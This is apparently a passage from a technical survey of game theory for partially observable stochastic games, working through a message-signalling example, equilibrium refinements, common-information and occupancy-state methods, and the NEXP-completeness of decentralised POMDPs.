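In the message game, dominance leaves a lot undecided. The 2004 algorithm would keep all four of agent 2's policies, because it prunes without using the starting probabilities and "always $L$" would be ideal if the state were certainly $L$. At the actual probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, "always $R$" strictly dominates "always $L$". None of the other three policies can be eliminated, because each is the unique best response to something agent 1 might do. Each way of decoding the message is the unique best response if agent 1 uses the matching code, and "always $R$" is the unique best response if agent 1 chooses between the two codes by tossing a coin. Agent 2's reward table is the same in all three versions, so this first round of elimination removes the same policy whether agent 1 is a partner or an opponent.

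### How to find an equilibrium, and why one exists

*State Uncertainty* finds a Nash equilibrium of a finite-horizon POSG by treating the table of complete plans as a game with a single move. One computes the expected rewards in each cell recursively by adding the reward for the actions at the roots to the expected reward of the subplans that the agents move to after each joint observation, then averaging over the starting distribution. A Nash equilibrium of this table is also a Nash equilibrium of the POSG, because a complete plan covers everything an agent might see.

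The difficulty is the size of the table. A plan specifies one action at every node of its tree, so for $d$ steps agent $i$ has

$$|A_i|^{\,(|\Omega_i|^d-1)/(|\Omega_i|-1)}$$

plans. For a caregiver this gives 2,187 plans for three steps and 14,348,907 for four. The four-step table has about 200 trillion cells.

*State Uncertainty* suggests pruning dominated plans before solving the table. In its two-step example with the caregivers, pruning leaves each caregiver with one of three candidate plans, and the two remaining plans form the best pair. In general, an equilibrium of the pruned table is also an equilibrium of the full one, since a discarded plan would not have given its agent a higher reward. But pruning can remove other equilibria. In the game where agent 1 gets a fixed reward, it can remove the informative equilibria and leave only an uninformative one.

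*Nash Equilibria in Partial-Information Games on Markov Chains* (Hespanha and Prandini, 2001) shows that a finite two-player game of this kind may have no equilibrium in deterministic policies but always has one if the players may randomise. Rock-paper-scissors, as a POSG with one step, is the simplest example of a game with no deterministic equilibrium, because every predictable move has a counter. The opposed version of the message game does have a deterministic equilibrium, in which agent 1 always sends $x$ and agent 2 ignores the message and always guesses $R$, although it looked similar to rock-paper-scissors when agent 2 kept trying to guess agent 1's code.

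Their existence proof starts from the table. Let each player choose a complete plan by lottery before the game begins. The table is finite, so by Nash's theorem some pair of lotteries is an equilibrium. It remains to turn each lottery into a policy that randomises during play. If $\rho(q)$ is the probability of plan $q$, the policy is

$$\pi_i(a\mid h)=\frac{\text{total }\rho\text{ of the plans that fit } h \text{ and then choose } a}{\text{total }\rho\text{ of the plans that fit } h}$$

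A plan fits a history $h$ if it would have chosen the actions in $h$ given the observations in $h$. Suppose a caregiver's lottery gives probability one half to feeding the baby at both steps and one half to ignoring it at both steps. The corresponding policy feeds with probability one half at the first step and repeats its first action at the second. Its second action therefore depends on its first, which is why Hespanha and Prandini let policies depend on past actions as well as observations. Converting a lottery into a policy leaves all expected rewards unchanged, and every randomised policy corresponds to some lottery. So if a player could gain by switching to another randomised policy, it could also have gained in the table, which contradicts the choice of lotteries.

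Agents using a mixed-strategy equilibrium have to choose their plans at random, with the probabilities the equilibrium specifies. *State Uncertainty* mentions random selection as an option, but for simplicity its code returns each agent's most probable plan. In rock-paper-scissors, this would give each player one fixed move, and at least one player could then do better by switching to another.

Hespanha and Prandini also derive a test that avoids the table. Two policies form an equilibrium if and only if there is a function for each player that assigns an expected future cost to every history that can occur, and each player's policy minimises that player's cost after every such history. The test resembles Bellman's equation, but each player's costs depend on the other's policy, so both functions must satisfy their conditions simultaneously. Hespanha and Prandini offer no efficient way to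 find these functions.

### Which equilibrium?

The common version of the message game has three kinds of equilibrium. If agent 1 sends $x$ for $L$ and $y$ for $R$, and agent 2 decodes the messages accordingly, both get 1. The reverse code also gives both 1. In the third kind, agent 1's messages carry too little information to be useful, for instance because it always sends $x$, and agent 2 always guesses $R$. Both then get 0.7. Agent 1 cannot raise this payoff alone because agent 2 ignores its messages, and agent 2 cannot raise it alone because the messages would not improve its guess.

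Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi raise two objections to using equilibrium to control an agent. First, there may be several equilibria and no clear way to choose among them (non-uniqueness). Second, an equilibrium does not specify what an agent should do if it believes the others may depart from it (incompleteness).

Both objections apply to agent 2. Suppose it thinks that agent 1 uses $x$ for $L$ with probability $c$ and otherwise uses the reverse code. If it guesses $L$ after $x$ and $R$ after $y$, it is right with probability $c$, but it can be right with probability 0.7 by ignoring the message. At $c=0.5$ it should therefore ignore the message, even though both agents want the same thing and both codes are equilibria. It should use the message only if it is more than 70% confident in one of the codes. It should also ignore the message if the agents have agreed on a code but agent 1 mixes up the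 messages more than 30% of the time. The equilibria don't determine $c$ or agent 1's error rate.

A common way to handle multiple equilibria is to add a selection rule. If agents choose the equilibrium with the highest common reward, they avoid the one worth 0.7, and Bernstein and colleagues remark that selection is more straightforward when agents cooperate. But the two codes earn the same reward, so a rule that treats the messages alike cannot choose between them. The only equilibrium that treats the messages alike has agent 1 send either one at random, and is worth 0.7. To get 1, the agents need something from outside the POSG, such as a shared habit of using the alphabetically first message for the alphabetically first state.

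When agents have different rewards, game theorists disagree about which rules should select an equilibrium. Binmore (1987), in *Modeling Rational Players*, wrote that one could easily name at least ten rival equilibrium notions for games in which moves convey information, each with a serious claim to be the right one. Dekel, in *Discussion of "Foundations of Game Theory"*, defends the Bayesian approach against much of Binmore's criticism but agrees that assumptions about rationality alone have done little to solve the problem of multiple equilibria. Dekel asks how players could know which equilibrium is right if game theorists don't. Players may learn this from something outside the model, but adding it to the model may change the game.

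### Should an agent assume that the others are in equilibrium?

An earlier version of the incompleteness objection comes from Kadane and Larkey (1982), who argued in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* that an agent's opinion about what other players will do is a subjective probability like any other. On this view, distinctions such as the one between games with opposed rewards and other games matter much less. *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium* summarises their position as treating whether the other players are rational, and what they want and believe, as empirical questions. No standard of rationality determines which probabilities a player should assign to the others' choices, so players can all be rational without reaching a Nash equilibrium.

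Harsanyi (1982), in *Comment---Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, replied that Kadane and Larkey were ignoring information. He argued that if the players are rational and expect each other to be, this should affect the probabilities they assign to each other's actions, and solution concepts specify precisely how. He also thought game theory could help players form reasonable expectations even when they doubt each other's rationality.

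The mixed version of the message game supports Harsanyi. Agent 1 would always send whichever message made $L$ the likelier guess, so agent 2 guesses $R$ after both messages in every equilibrium. If agent 2 worked from a vague prior over agent 1's four policies, without considering what agent 1 wants, it might decode the messages and do worse as a result. Kadane and Larkey's agent could take agent 1's motives into account, but then it would be using the information Harsanyi had in mind. In the common version this information doesn't help, because both codes are consistent with what agent 1 wants.

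Bonanno (1991), in *The Logic of Rational Play in Games of Perfect Information*, calls it a basic tenet of the field that a rational solution, if one exists, must be a Nash equilibrium. The usual argument supposes that theory picks out one solution and that everyone knows the theory. Each player could then work out what the others would do, and would follow the theory only if its own part was a best response. The weak point is the assumption that theory picks out one solution, which it does not do when two codes are equally good.

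It is also unclear what a rational agent should conclude when another agent acts unexpectedly. Binmore's *Rationality and Backward Induction* considers games in which everyone sees every move and theorists find the solution by reasoning back from the end. If a player departs from that solution, the others have evidence that the player does not reason as the theory assumes, and Binmore argues that rational players would not then necessarily follow the solution. Binmore says this view became generally accepted, although Aumann has since published a formal defence of the older view.

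### Who can use an equilibrium

van Damme (1994), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, defines an equilibrium as an outcome that is self-enforcing: if someone recommends it to the players, none of them has an incentive to deviate. An adviser who addresses all players can recommend one of the codes in the message game and expect them to follow it. An adviser to agent 2 alone has no such power, because agent 1 never hears the recommendation.

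Shoham and colleagues distinguish five aims of research on multi-agent learning, and equilibrium has a different role in each. Some researchers use learning as a way to compute an equilibrium. In fictitious play, for example, each simulated player responds to the average of the other's past moves, and in games with opposed rewards this average approaches an equilibrium. In a small literature, researchers study which learning rules are in equilibrium with each other, so that no agent would gain by learning differently. Shoham and colleagues accept this as a legitimate theory, but could name only one example of it and note that some game theorists explicitly reject it.

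Others want to describe how people or organisations behave. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi accept equilibrium as a description of a system that has settled down. Mailath (1998), in *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, names two "heroic" assumptions behind it, that agents maximise and that their expectations of each other are correct. Erev and Roth (2007), in *Multi-agent learning and the descriptive value of simple models*, report how well equilibrium predicted behaviour in ten randomly chosen games with opposed interests and two options per player. It predicted a pair's behaviour slightly better than watching one other pair play the same game did, but worse than watching two. A simple learning model, in which players drift towards whatever has recently paid more, was more accurate than the average behaviour of 16 other pairs.

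Such learning models also have limits. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Erev and Roth describe an experiment in which people played it 300 times. In the last 50 rounds, players with a fixed partner cooperated 65% of the time, compared with 15% for players who changed partners after every round. The simple models predict that cooperation will decline, which fits the players who changed partners but not those with a fixed partner, who had reason to reward and punish each other.

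The remaining two aims concern design. If one designer sets every agent's policy, the designer can simply choose one of the two codes. Shoham and colleagues point out that equilibrium analysis is then rarely needed, since the agents are not free to deviate. With a common reward, the best joint policy is an equilibrium anyway, because a change that helped one agent would help them all. But an equilibrium is not always the best joint policy, and a designer who improves one agent at a time can get stuck at the uninformative equilibrium worth 0.7, where changing any one agent's policy does not help. When rewards differ, the equilibrium condition matters to the designer only if the agents, or their owners, can later change their policies. In the mixed version, this condition would rule out the plan that gives each agent 0.65.

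The designer of a single agent wants it to earn a high reward against the opponents it is likely to meet. For this purpose, Shoham and colleagues do not regard convergence to equilibrium as a goal in itself. Their criterion for repeated games requires the agent to do nearly as well as possible against a chosen class of opponents, get nearly its guaranteed minimum against everyone else, and do well against copies of itself.

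Replies to their article questioned how much game theory can help such a designer. *What evolutionary game theory tells us about multiagent learning* (2007) agrees with much of it but finds the field's central concerns rather narrow. Stone (2007), in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, goes further, using robot soccer as an example. Each player has 10 teammates and 11 opponents, sees only part of the field and makes a decision ten times a second. The match is formally a game, but Stone saw little hope of finding any kind of equilibrium with the methods of the time, and thought that modelling it as one did little to help a team play. Stone's own players instead learned separate skills, such as how and where to pass against particular opponents, without an explicit model of what those opponents would do.

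## How equilibrium definitions supply the missing beliefs

In the message game, agent 2 can't tell how likely $L$ is after $x$ because the POSG doesn't specify agent 1's policy. An equilibrium does, so if both agents know which equilibrium they are playing, agent 2 can use Bayes' rule to compute its belief. Bayes' rule gives no belief after messages that agent 1 never sends in that equilibrium. Those messages still matter, because the way agent 2 would respond may be why agent 1 doesn't send them. Economists have dealt with this by adding beliefs to the definition of equilibrium. Control theorists and computer scientists have looked for something that all the agents can use in place of a POMDP's belief state.

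### Threats that nobody would carry out

Suppose agent 2 also has a third reply in the common version, "abort", which gives both agents −1 whatever the state. If agent 1 always sends $x$, while agent 2 guesses $R$ after $x$ and aborts after $y$, both have an expected payoff of 0.7. Agent 1 would get −1 whenever it sent $y$, so it can't gain by changing its policy. Agent 2 can't gain either, since $R$ is its best guess after $x$ and it never receives $y$. These policies are therefore a Nash equilibrium.

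If $y$ did arrive, however, agent 2 would have no reason to abort. Let $\mu$ be the probability it would then assign to $L$. Guessing $L$ would earn $\mu$ and guessing $R$ would earn $1-\mu$, so the better guess earns at least 0.5 whatever $\mu$ is, while aborting earns −1. Nash equilibrium permits the threat because it compares policies by their expected reward from the start of play, which the reply to $y$ does not affect. Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis (2015), in *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information*, therefore look for equilibria in which no agent can gain by deviating at any stage.

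When all agents have the same information, the usual way to achieve this is subgame perfection, which requires the policies to form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. A subgame is the rest of the game from a point at which every agent knows all that has happened so far. Fink's equilibria of stochastic games follow the same idea, because the policies must form a Nash equilibrium from every state.

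Subgame perfection does not rule out the threat to abort. After $y$, agent 2 does not know whether the state is $L$ or $R$, so the rest of the game has no definite starting point, and its expected rewards cannot be computed without a probability for $L$. The only subgame is therefore the whole game, where the threat is consistent with equilibrium. If the state became public together with the message, a separate subgame would follow each combination of state and message, and subgame perfection would rule out aborting. In a typical POSG the agents always have some private information, so separate subgames seldom occur.

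### Beliefs as part of the equilibrium

A perfect Bayesian equilibrium consists of a policy for each agent and a belief $\mu_i(h_i)$ for each agent after every history it could observe, including histories that the policies never produce. It has to meet two conditions. One is sequential rationality: after every history, the rest of an agent's policy must be a best response given its belief. For a game that ends at step $T$,

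$$\pi_i\in\arg\max_{\pi_i'}\;\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{T}R_i(s_k,\mathbf a_k)\;\Big|\;h_i^t,\;\mu_i(h_i^t),\;\pi_i',\;\pi_{-i}\Big]\qquad\text{for every } h_i^t$$

The other condition is consistency, which means that the beliefs must follow from the policies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies.

Sequential rationality rules out the threat to abort, since no belief makes aborting a best response. But an equilibrium with a reward of 0.7 still exists, in which agent 1 always sends $x$ and agent 2 guesses $R$ after either message, as long as agent 2 assigns $L$ a probability of at most 0.5 after seeing $y$.

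If agent 1 never sends $y$, Ouyang and colleagues allow agent 2 to hold any belief after $y$ that the environment itself does not rule out. Both states are compatible with $y$, so agent 2 may give $L$ any probability from 0 to 1. If agent 2 also had a sensor that never shows green in state $L$, it would have to give $L$ probability 0 after $y$ and a green signal, even though $y$ was unexpected.

Sequential equilibrium, which the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982, derives these beliefs from small mistakes. Suppose agent 1 means to send $x$ every time but sends $y$ by accident with probability $\varepsilon_L$ in state $L$ and $\varepsilon_R$ in state $R$. Now $y$ has a positive probability, and Bayes' rule gives

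$$\mu=\frac{0.3\,\varepsilon_L}{0.3\,\varepsilon_L+0.7\,\varepsilon_R}$$

The beliefs in a sequential equilibrium must be the limit of beliefs calculated this way as the probabilities of mistakes go to zero. If mistakes are equally likely in both states, the limit is 0.3. But if $\varepsilon_R$ shrinks much faster than $\varepsilon_L$, for instance as its square, the limit is 1, and if $\varepsilon_L$ shrinks much faster, it is 0. The definition does not fix the relative rates, so agent 2 may again believe anything.

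The two definitions differ more when several agents see the same unexpected message. If a third agent also sees only the message and makes its own guess, the conditions of Ouyang and colleagues allow agent 2 to respond to $y$ with a belief of 0.9 in $L$ and agent 3 with a belief of 0.1. In a sequential equilibrium, both agents must derive their beliefs from the same mistakes, so their beliefs must agree.

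### When the outcome depends on an arbitrary belief

In the mixed version, agent 1 wants agent 2 to guess $L$ in both states. If agent 1 always sends $x$, agent 2's belief in $L$ stays at 0.3, so it guesses $R$ and agent 1 gets nothing. Agent 1 will keep to this policy only if sending $y$ would do no better, so agent 2 must guess $R$ after $y$ as well. That is a best response only if agent 2's belief in $L$ after $y$ is at most 0.5, so "always $x$" is part of a perfect Bayesian equilibrium exactly when agent 2 would hold such a belief. Neither Bayes' rule nor small mistakes determine whether it would.

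Little hangs on this in the mixed version itself. Agent 1 could ignore the state and choose its message at random, in which case both messages occur, the belief is 0.3 after each, and agent 2 guesses $R$ as before. But a small change to the game gives the arbitrary belief real consequences. Reverse the probabilities, so that $L$ has probability 0.7, and charge agent 1 a fee of 0.1 for sending $x$. There are now two quite different equilibria:

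- Agent 1 always sends $y$, and agent 2 guesses $L$ after either message. Agent 1 gets 1.
- Agent 1 always sends $x$. Agent 2 guesses $L$ after $x$ but would take $y$ as a sign of $R$ and guess accordingly. Agent 1 gets 0.9, because it pays the fee every time to avoid being misunderstood.

The second equilibrium is both perfect Bayesian and sequential. The mistakes that support it need only be at least 7/3 times as frequent in state $R$ as in state $L$. The equilibrium still seems odd, since agent 1 has the same incentives in both states and $y$ is no more natural in $R$ than in $L$.

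Ouyang and colleagues mention a simple convention for events of probability zero. The agents can use the "signalling-free belief", which they calculate from the environment and everyone's observed actions without drawing any conclusion from the fact that an agent chose those actions. In the altered game, agent 2 would still give $L$ a probability of 0.7 after $y$ and guess $L$, so agent 1 would stop paying the fee. In the original mixed version, the signalling-free belief is 0.3, and "always $x$" remains an equilibrium. The convention gives a definite answer in both games, but Ouyang and colleagues offer it for convenience and don't derive it from rationality. Many of the rival equilibrium notions that Binmore complained about are further restrictions on beliefs after events of probability zero.

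Adding beliefs to the definition also does not make an equilibrium easy to find. Beliefs and policies still depend on each other, so one can't simply work backwards from the last step. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this circularity to signalling, in which an agent's action reveals private information that the others then use. Signalling can occur even if the information affects only the sender's rewards, since the others can use it to predict what the sender will do next. Signalling disappears when the private information affects nobody's rewards from the next step on.

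### Reasoning from what everyone knows

Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues (2012), in *Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information*, found a class of games in which one can work backwards despite private information. They divide what each agent knows into common information, which all the agents have, and private information. They then replace each agent with a virtual player that sees only the common information. Because a suitable action depends on what the agent privately knows, the virtual player chooses a prescription, which is a rule that assigns an action to every possible piece of private information. The agent then applies the rule to its own private information to get its action.

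The agents in the message game start with no common information. Agent 1's coordinator has four deterministic prescriptions, one for each way of assigning messages to the two states. Once agent 1 sends its message, it becomes common information. Agent 2 knows nothing else, so its coordinator chooses a guess.

Nothing about the agents' behaviour changes, since any policy can be split up in this way. Nayyar and colleagues show that every Nash equilibrium of the original game corresponds to one between the coordinators, and vice versa. The advantage is that all coordinators have the same information. They can therefore share a public belief, which gives the probability of each combination of the state and the agents' private information, given the common information $c_t$:

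$$\beta_t(s,p_1,p_2)=\Pr(s_t=s,\;p_1^t=p_1,\;p_2^t=p_2\mid c_t)$$

Nayyar and colleagues assume that $\beta_t$ does not depend on the policies that led to $c_t$, which lets them use it like the state of a stochastic game. Cai and colleagues also make this assumption, called strategy independence of beliefs. One can then start at the last step, solve a one-step game for each possible public belief, and use the resulting expected rewards as the future rewards in the step before.

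They demonstrate this on a two-step problem in which the state is 0 or 1, agent 1 sees it, and agent 2 sees it with an error rate of one third. Both agents share their observations and actions one step late, so the public belief at the second step depends only on the first state and whether the two actions matched, and it can take only three values. Solving backwards gives an equilibrium in which each agent first chooses 1 after observing 0 and 0 after observing 1, then chooses 1 at the second step whatever it observes. The number of one-step games grows at most exponentially with the horizon, far more slowly than the number of complete policies.

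In finite games that meet the assumptions, an equilibrium of this kind always exists, provided the agents may randomise. *Common Information based Markov Perfect Equilibria for Linear-Gaussian Games with Asymmetric Information* (2014) notes that the coordinators' game may also have other Nash equilibria, in which the coordinators respond to details of the past that the public belief leaves out.

Strategy independence holds in the two-step problem because the delay is short. By the time the agents choose again, everyone has seen the previous actions, so it no longer matters which policies produced them. With a delay of two steps, the current state may depend on an action that an agent has not yet disclosed. The others can estimate that action only from the agent's policy, so strategy independence fails. It still holds with longer delays if actions don't influence the state and the agents share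 only their observations, as when several forecasters observe the same weather.

Without the assumption, a coordinator has to know the other coordinators' prescriptions to update the public belief, but it never sees them. Suppose the agents in the mixed version expect $x$ to mean $L$ and $y$ to mean $R$, and agent 1 secretly switches to sending $x$ every time. After $x$, agent 2 still computes a public belief of 1 in $L$, but the correct probability is 0.3. In a longer game, agent 1's coordinator would benefit from tracking both numbers, the correct one to judge the situation and the mistaken one to predict agent 2. Its best response would then depend on more than the public belief, so backward induction over public beliefs alone would not check every deviation. Agents with a common reward function avoid this problem because one planner can choose all the prescriptions together.

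Ouyang and colleagues extend the method to games with signalling by making the rule for updating the public belief part of the equilibrium. At each step, working backwards in time, the rule must agree with the prescriptions, and each prescription must be a best response given the rule. They assume that everyone sees all actions and that each agent has its own local state. In these games they can check a proposed solution step by step, but their proof that a solution exists covers only a subclass.

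### Recording which information is public

The common-information approach requires knowing what information the agents share, which the POSG's tuple does not record directly. *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* (Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues) therefore proposes the factored-observation stochastic game, a POSG in which each agent's observation has a private part and a public part that is the same for all agents.

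A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. It is public if the agents learned it in a way that makes all this obvious, for example by seeing a dealer place a card face up. Working out what is common knowledge can be hard. A traveller may know that a friend would gladly come to the airport, and the friend may know that the traveller would be pleased, but unless they have talked about it, the traveller should probably take a taxi. Public information is easier to identify because it is usually part of the rules of a game.

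The factored model is equivalent to the POSG, since one can ignore the division and treat the two parts as one observation. Kovařík and colleagues show that one can unfold any factored-observation game into a classical game tree, and that any such tree comes from a factored-observation game if the agents remember their past and can tell the time. However, the classical tree does not record who observed what and when, and one generally can't recover this information from it. Programs for poker and for the cooperative card game Hanabi need this information because they break the game into parts according to what is public.

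Dividing observations into public and private parts does not add a solution concept, and it helps only if some observations are public. Suppose the channel in the message game sometimes swapped the two messages and agent 1 never learned which one arrived. The agents would then have no common information beyond the rules, so their coordinators would learn nothing during play and would have to choose complete plans before it starts.

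### Occupancy states

A planner who chooses all the agents' policies can work backwards even if nothing is public. The planner doesn't know what any agent has seen, but does know the policies, and can compute the probability of every combination of a state and the agents' histories. This distribution is the occupancy state. If we write it as $\sigma_t$ and use $\mathbf h=(h_1,\dots,h_n)$ for the joint history, then without public observations the next occupancy state is

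$$\sigma_{t+1}\big(s',(\mathbf h,\mathbf a,\mathbf o)\big)=\sum_{s}\sigma_t(s,\mathbf h)\;\prod_i\pi_i(a_i\mid h_i)\;P(s',\mathbf o\mid s,\mathbf a)$$

The planner knows the factor $\pi_i$ that agent 2 lacked in the message game, because the planner chose it. The formula also contains no division, so it is still defined when some events have probability zero. If agent 1 sends $x$ in $L$ and $y$ in $R$, the occupancy state after the message gives probability 0.3 to $L$ with $x$ and 0.7 to $R$ with $y$. If agent 1 always sends $x$, the probabilities are 0.3 for $L$ with $x$ and 0.7 for $R$ with $x$.

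Cunha, Castellini and colleagues (2023), in *On Convex Optimal Value Functions For POSGs*, describe the planner as a trusted third party. The third party chooses a rule for each agent at each step during the planning phase, and each agent then applies its own rules to its own history during the execution phase. For the third party, the occupancy state contains as much information about future rewards as the full record of past rules and public observations, so it can serve as the state of a new game in which Bellman's method works again.

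The planner still needs a solution concept to define the optimal value of an occupancy state. Cunha and colleagues treat three classes of games over a finite horizon. With a common reward, the planner maximises that reward. With opposed rewards, it takes a maximum and a minimum. In leader-follower games, where one agent announces its policy beforehand, it maximises the leader's reward, assuming the follower gives a best response. The solution concept assigns a single value to every occupancy state in each of these classes, but it would not in most other games, because different Nash equilibria give the agents different rewards.

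Cunha and colleagues prove that, for all three classes, the optimal value is a convex function of the occupancy state. In the tiger problem, convexity lets the agent use a plan evaluated at one belief to get a lower bound on the optimal value at every other belief. Planners for the three classes can use similar bounds. With a common reward, the result holds for the probabilities as they stand, but for opposed rewards and leader-follower games, Cunha and colleagues first have to express the occupancy state in different coordinates.

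That qualification explains an apparent conflict with earlier work. In *On Bellman's Optimality Principle for zs-POSGs*, Buffet, Dibangoye and colleagues (2020) did not rely on convexity because it might fail when rewards are opposed. One agent's maximisation tends to make the value convex, while the other's minimisation tends to make it concave. They used a weaker property, that the value cannot change faster than a fixed multiple of the distance between two occupancy states. This let them prove that their algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium in finite time, but Cunha and colleagues point out that the resulting estimates can be imprecise.

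### Why an agent can't use the planner's state

The occupancy state is available to a planner who knows all the policies, but it does not replace an agent's belief state. Agent 2 can compute its belief from an occupancy state by keeping only the entries that match the message it received. During play, however, the agent has the message but not the occupancy state, and two occupancy states that correspond to different codes give it opposite beliefs after $x$. The same division appears in machine learning, where Cai and colleagues study methods that use the true state and all agents' observations during training in a simulator, although each agent must later act on its own information.

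The difference also affects which policies the planner finds. In *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs*, Escudie, Sabatelli and colleagues (2025) object that equilibria of the planner's game need not match equilibria of the original one, because neither player can observe the occupancy state. They raise the same objection to a related method in which both players publicly commit to their policies. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, once player 1 commits to equal probabilities, player 2 loses nothing by always playing rock. In the original game, an opponent free to respond would beat that policy every time.

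Escudie and colleagues' remedy for games with opposed rewards is to give each player an occupancy set, which contains every occupancy state that fits the player's own rules so far, whatever the opponent's rules have been. The two sets share only the true occupancy state. They prove that the resulting game preserves the values and equilibria of the original. In the message game, agent 1's set after the message contains a single occupancy state, but agent 2's set contains one for each policy that agent 1 might have used. Agent 2 still has no definite belief after $x$, but it can plan for the worst case instead because its opponent's rewards are opposed to its own.

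Opposed rewards also make beliefs after events of probability zero less important. *Conservative Policy Iteration for Zero-Sum POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye, 2026) judges each player's policy by its reward against an opponent who gives a best response, and chooses the opponent's beliefs after such events arbitrarily. If agent 1's policy is always to send $x$, agent 2's belief after $y$ is arbitrary, but it has no effect on the policy's reward. If agent 1 switches to $y$, the new policy is evaluated with beliefs that fit it. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, by contrast, agent 2's beliefs stay the same when agent 1 considers a deviation, so an arbitrary belief can determine whether agent 1 gains by deviating.

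### Forgetting the distant past

Occupancy states and public beliefs both become unwieldy in long games. The number of probabilities in an occupancy state grows exponentially with the horizon, and in an endless game the set of possible public beliefs is usually infinite. *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games* gives a bound on what agents lose if they remember only the last $\ell$ items of common information and the last $\ell$ items of private information. The shortened game has finitely many states and actions, so it has an equilibrium in policies that depend only on the remembered items. If the agents use these policies in the original game, none of them can gain more than $\varepsilon(\ell)$ by switching to any other policy, even one that uses the full history:

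$$\varepsilon(\ell)=\frac{2\bar r}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big[4f(\ell)+4\gamma\,g(\ell)+\max_i f_i(\ell)\Big]$$

Here $\bar r$ is the largest possible reward or penalty in one step. The other terms bound the errors that forgetting can cause: $f$ in the public belief, $g$ in predictions of the next item of common information, and $f_i$ in agent $i$'s private belief. The theorem assumes that these bounds approach zero as $\ell$ grows, so old information must gradually lose its relevance. The assumption would fail in a rescue where the victim never moves and only the first signal is informative, because the agents would eventually forget that signal.

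In one family of games that meets the conditions, an agent steers a hidden global state, all agents see the same noisy signal of it, and the environment redraws the other agents' private states at every step. The errors in these games shrink geometrically in $\ell$, with $g=0$ and $f=f_i=\alpha^\ell$. Here $\alpha$ is small if the next global state depends little on the present one and no signal is much more likely in one state than in another. For example, $\alpha$ is 0.5 if changing the present state alters the probabilities of the next one by at most 0.25 and no signal is more than twice as likely in one state as in another.

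With $\alpha=0.5$, rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the bound is $1000\times0.5^\ell$. Total discounted rewards lie between −10 and 10, so the loss cannot exceed 20, and the bound is uninformative until $\ell=6$, where it is about 16. It falls below 0.1 at $\ell=14$. If each item of common information can take four values, there are about 268 million possible memories of the common information alone at that length. The actual loss may be much smaller than the bound, so a shorter memory may be enough.

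The theorem also assumes strategy independence of beliefs. It guarantees only that the policies form a Nash equilibrium, so they may still depend on threats like agent 2's threat to abort.

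## Agents that share one reward

When all agents have the same reward function, $J_1,\dots,J_n$ are a single function $J$. A designer who sets every policy then has a clear objective, which defines what it means to solve a Dec-POMDP:

$$\max_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n}J(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)$$

The designer doesn't need an equilibrium concept, or randomisation either, because some deterministic joint policy is always optimal. But finding an optimal joint policy is much harder than solving a POMDP, and the objective becomes ambiguous again when different designers set the agents' policies.

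### The best joint policy

Each policy can use only its own agent's history, which limits what the team can achieve. The two rescuers' private signals each point to the correct door 80% of the time. Suppose the rescuers have to lift the victim together, so the team gets 1 if both enter the correct door and 0 otherwise. If each follows its own signal, the expected reward is 0.64. A coordinator who saw both signals and sent both rescuers to the same door could get an expected reward of 0.8.

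Now suppose the team also loses 0.5 whenever the rescuers split up, which happens 32% of the time if they follow their signals. The expected reward for following the signals falls to 0.48. Sending both rescuers to the left-hand door regardless of their signals gives 0.5, and no joint policy does better. Under the best plan, the rescuers therefore ignore two fairly reliable signals, which a lone rescuer would never do.

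A joint policy can also fall short of the best even when no single agent can improve it. In one equilibrium of the common message game, for example, agent 1 always sends $x$ and the team gets 0.7. A designer who adjusts one agent at a time could still improve on this equilibrium by first giving agent 1 a code, which leaves the reward unchanged, and then letting agent 2 decode the messages. But if sending $y$ reduced the team's reward by even 0.01, the first step would lower the reward, and the designer would have to consider changing both agents at once.

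### The cost of finding it

Complexity theorists turn the maximisation into a yes-or-no question: given a Dec-POMDP, a horizon and a number $K$, does any joint policy have an expected total reward of at least $K$? *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first published in 2000) proves that this question is NEXP-complete for two or more agents, even if the horizon is shorter than the number of states. NEXP-complete problems are the hardest in NEXP, the class of problems for which one can check a proposed solution, which may be exponentially long, in exponential time.

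For an MDP, the same question is P-complete, so it is solvable in polynomial time. For a POMDP it is PSPACE-complete, so it is solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Most theorists believe that PSPACE-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, but nobody has proved it. The Dec-POMDP question provably has no such algorithm, because P and NEXP are known to differ. Bernstein and colleagues expect exact algorithms for Dec-POMDPs to need doubly exponential time in the worst case, compared with exponential time for a POMDP.

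Their proof helps explain the difference. It starts from the problem of deciding whether an $n$ by $n$ grid can be filled with tiles from a given set so that all neighbours match and a particular tile is in the corner. They turn this puzzle into a game for two agents. The environment picks two positions at random and shows one to each agent, and each agent then names a tile. The team's reward is $-1$ if the answers could not belong to the same correct tiling, for instance because the positions are adjacent and the tiles don't match, and 0 otherwise. The agents can guarantee a reward of 0 if and only if the puzzle has a solution.

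Since the environment reveals the positions one binary digit at a time, the game has only about $4\log_2 n$ steps. For $n=1024$ that is 40 steps, but the grid has over a million cells, and each agent's policy must specify an answer for every cell. A single agent that saw both positions could simply name any two tiles that fit together, without considering its answers for other positions. Two agents that each see only one position have to follow the same complete tiling.

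In a POMDP, the best action after one history doesn't depend on what the agent would have done after a different observation. In a Dec-POMDP, agent 1's best action depends on what agent 2 would do after every history it might have had, and agent 2's best actions depend in turn on what agent 1 would do after its other histories. Planning with occupancy states organises the search for a joint policy but doesn't make the worst case easy. Having an agent on the team that knows the state but cannot act or communicate doesn't help either. Bernstein and colleagues use such an agent to show that the problem is equally hard for three agents whose observations together reveal the state.

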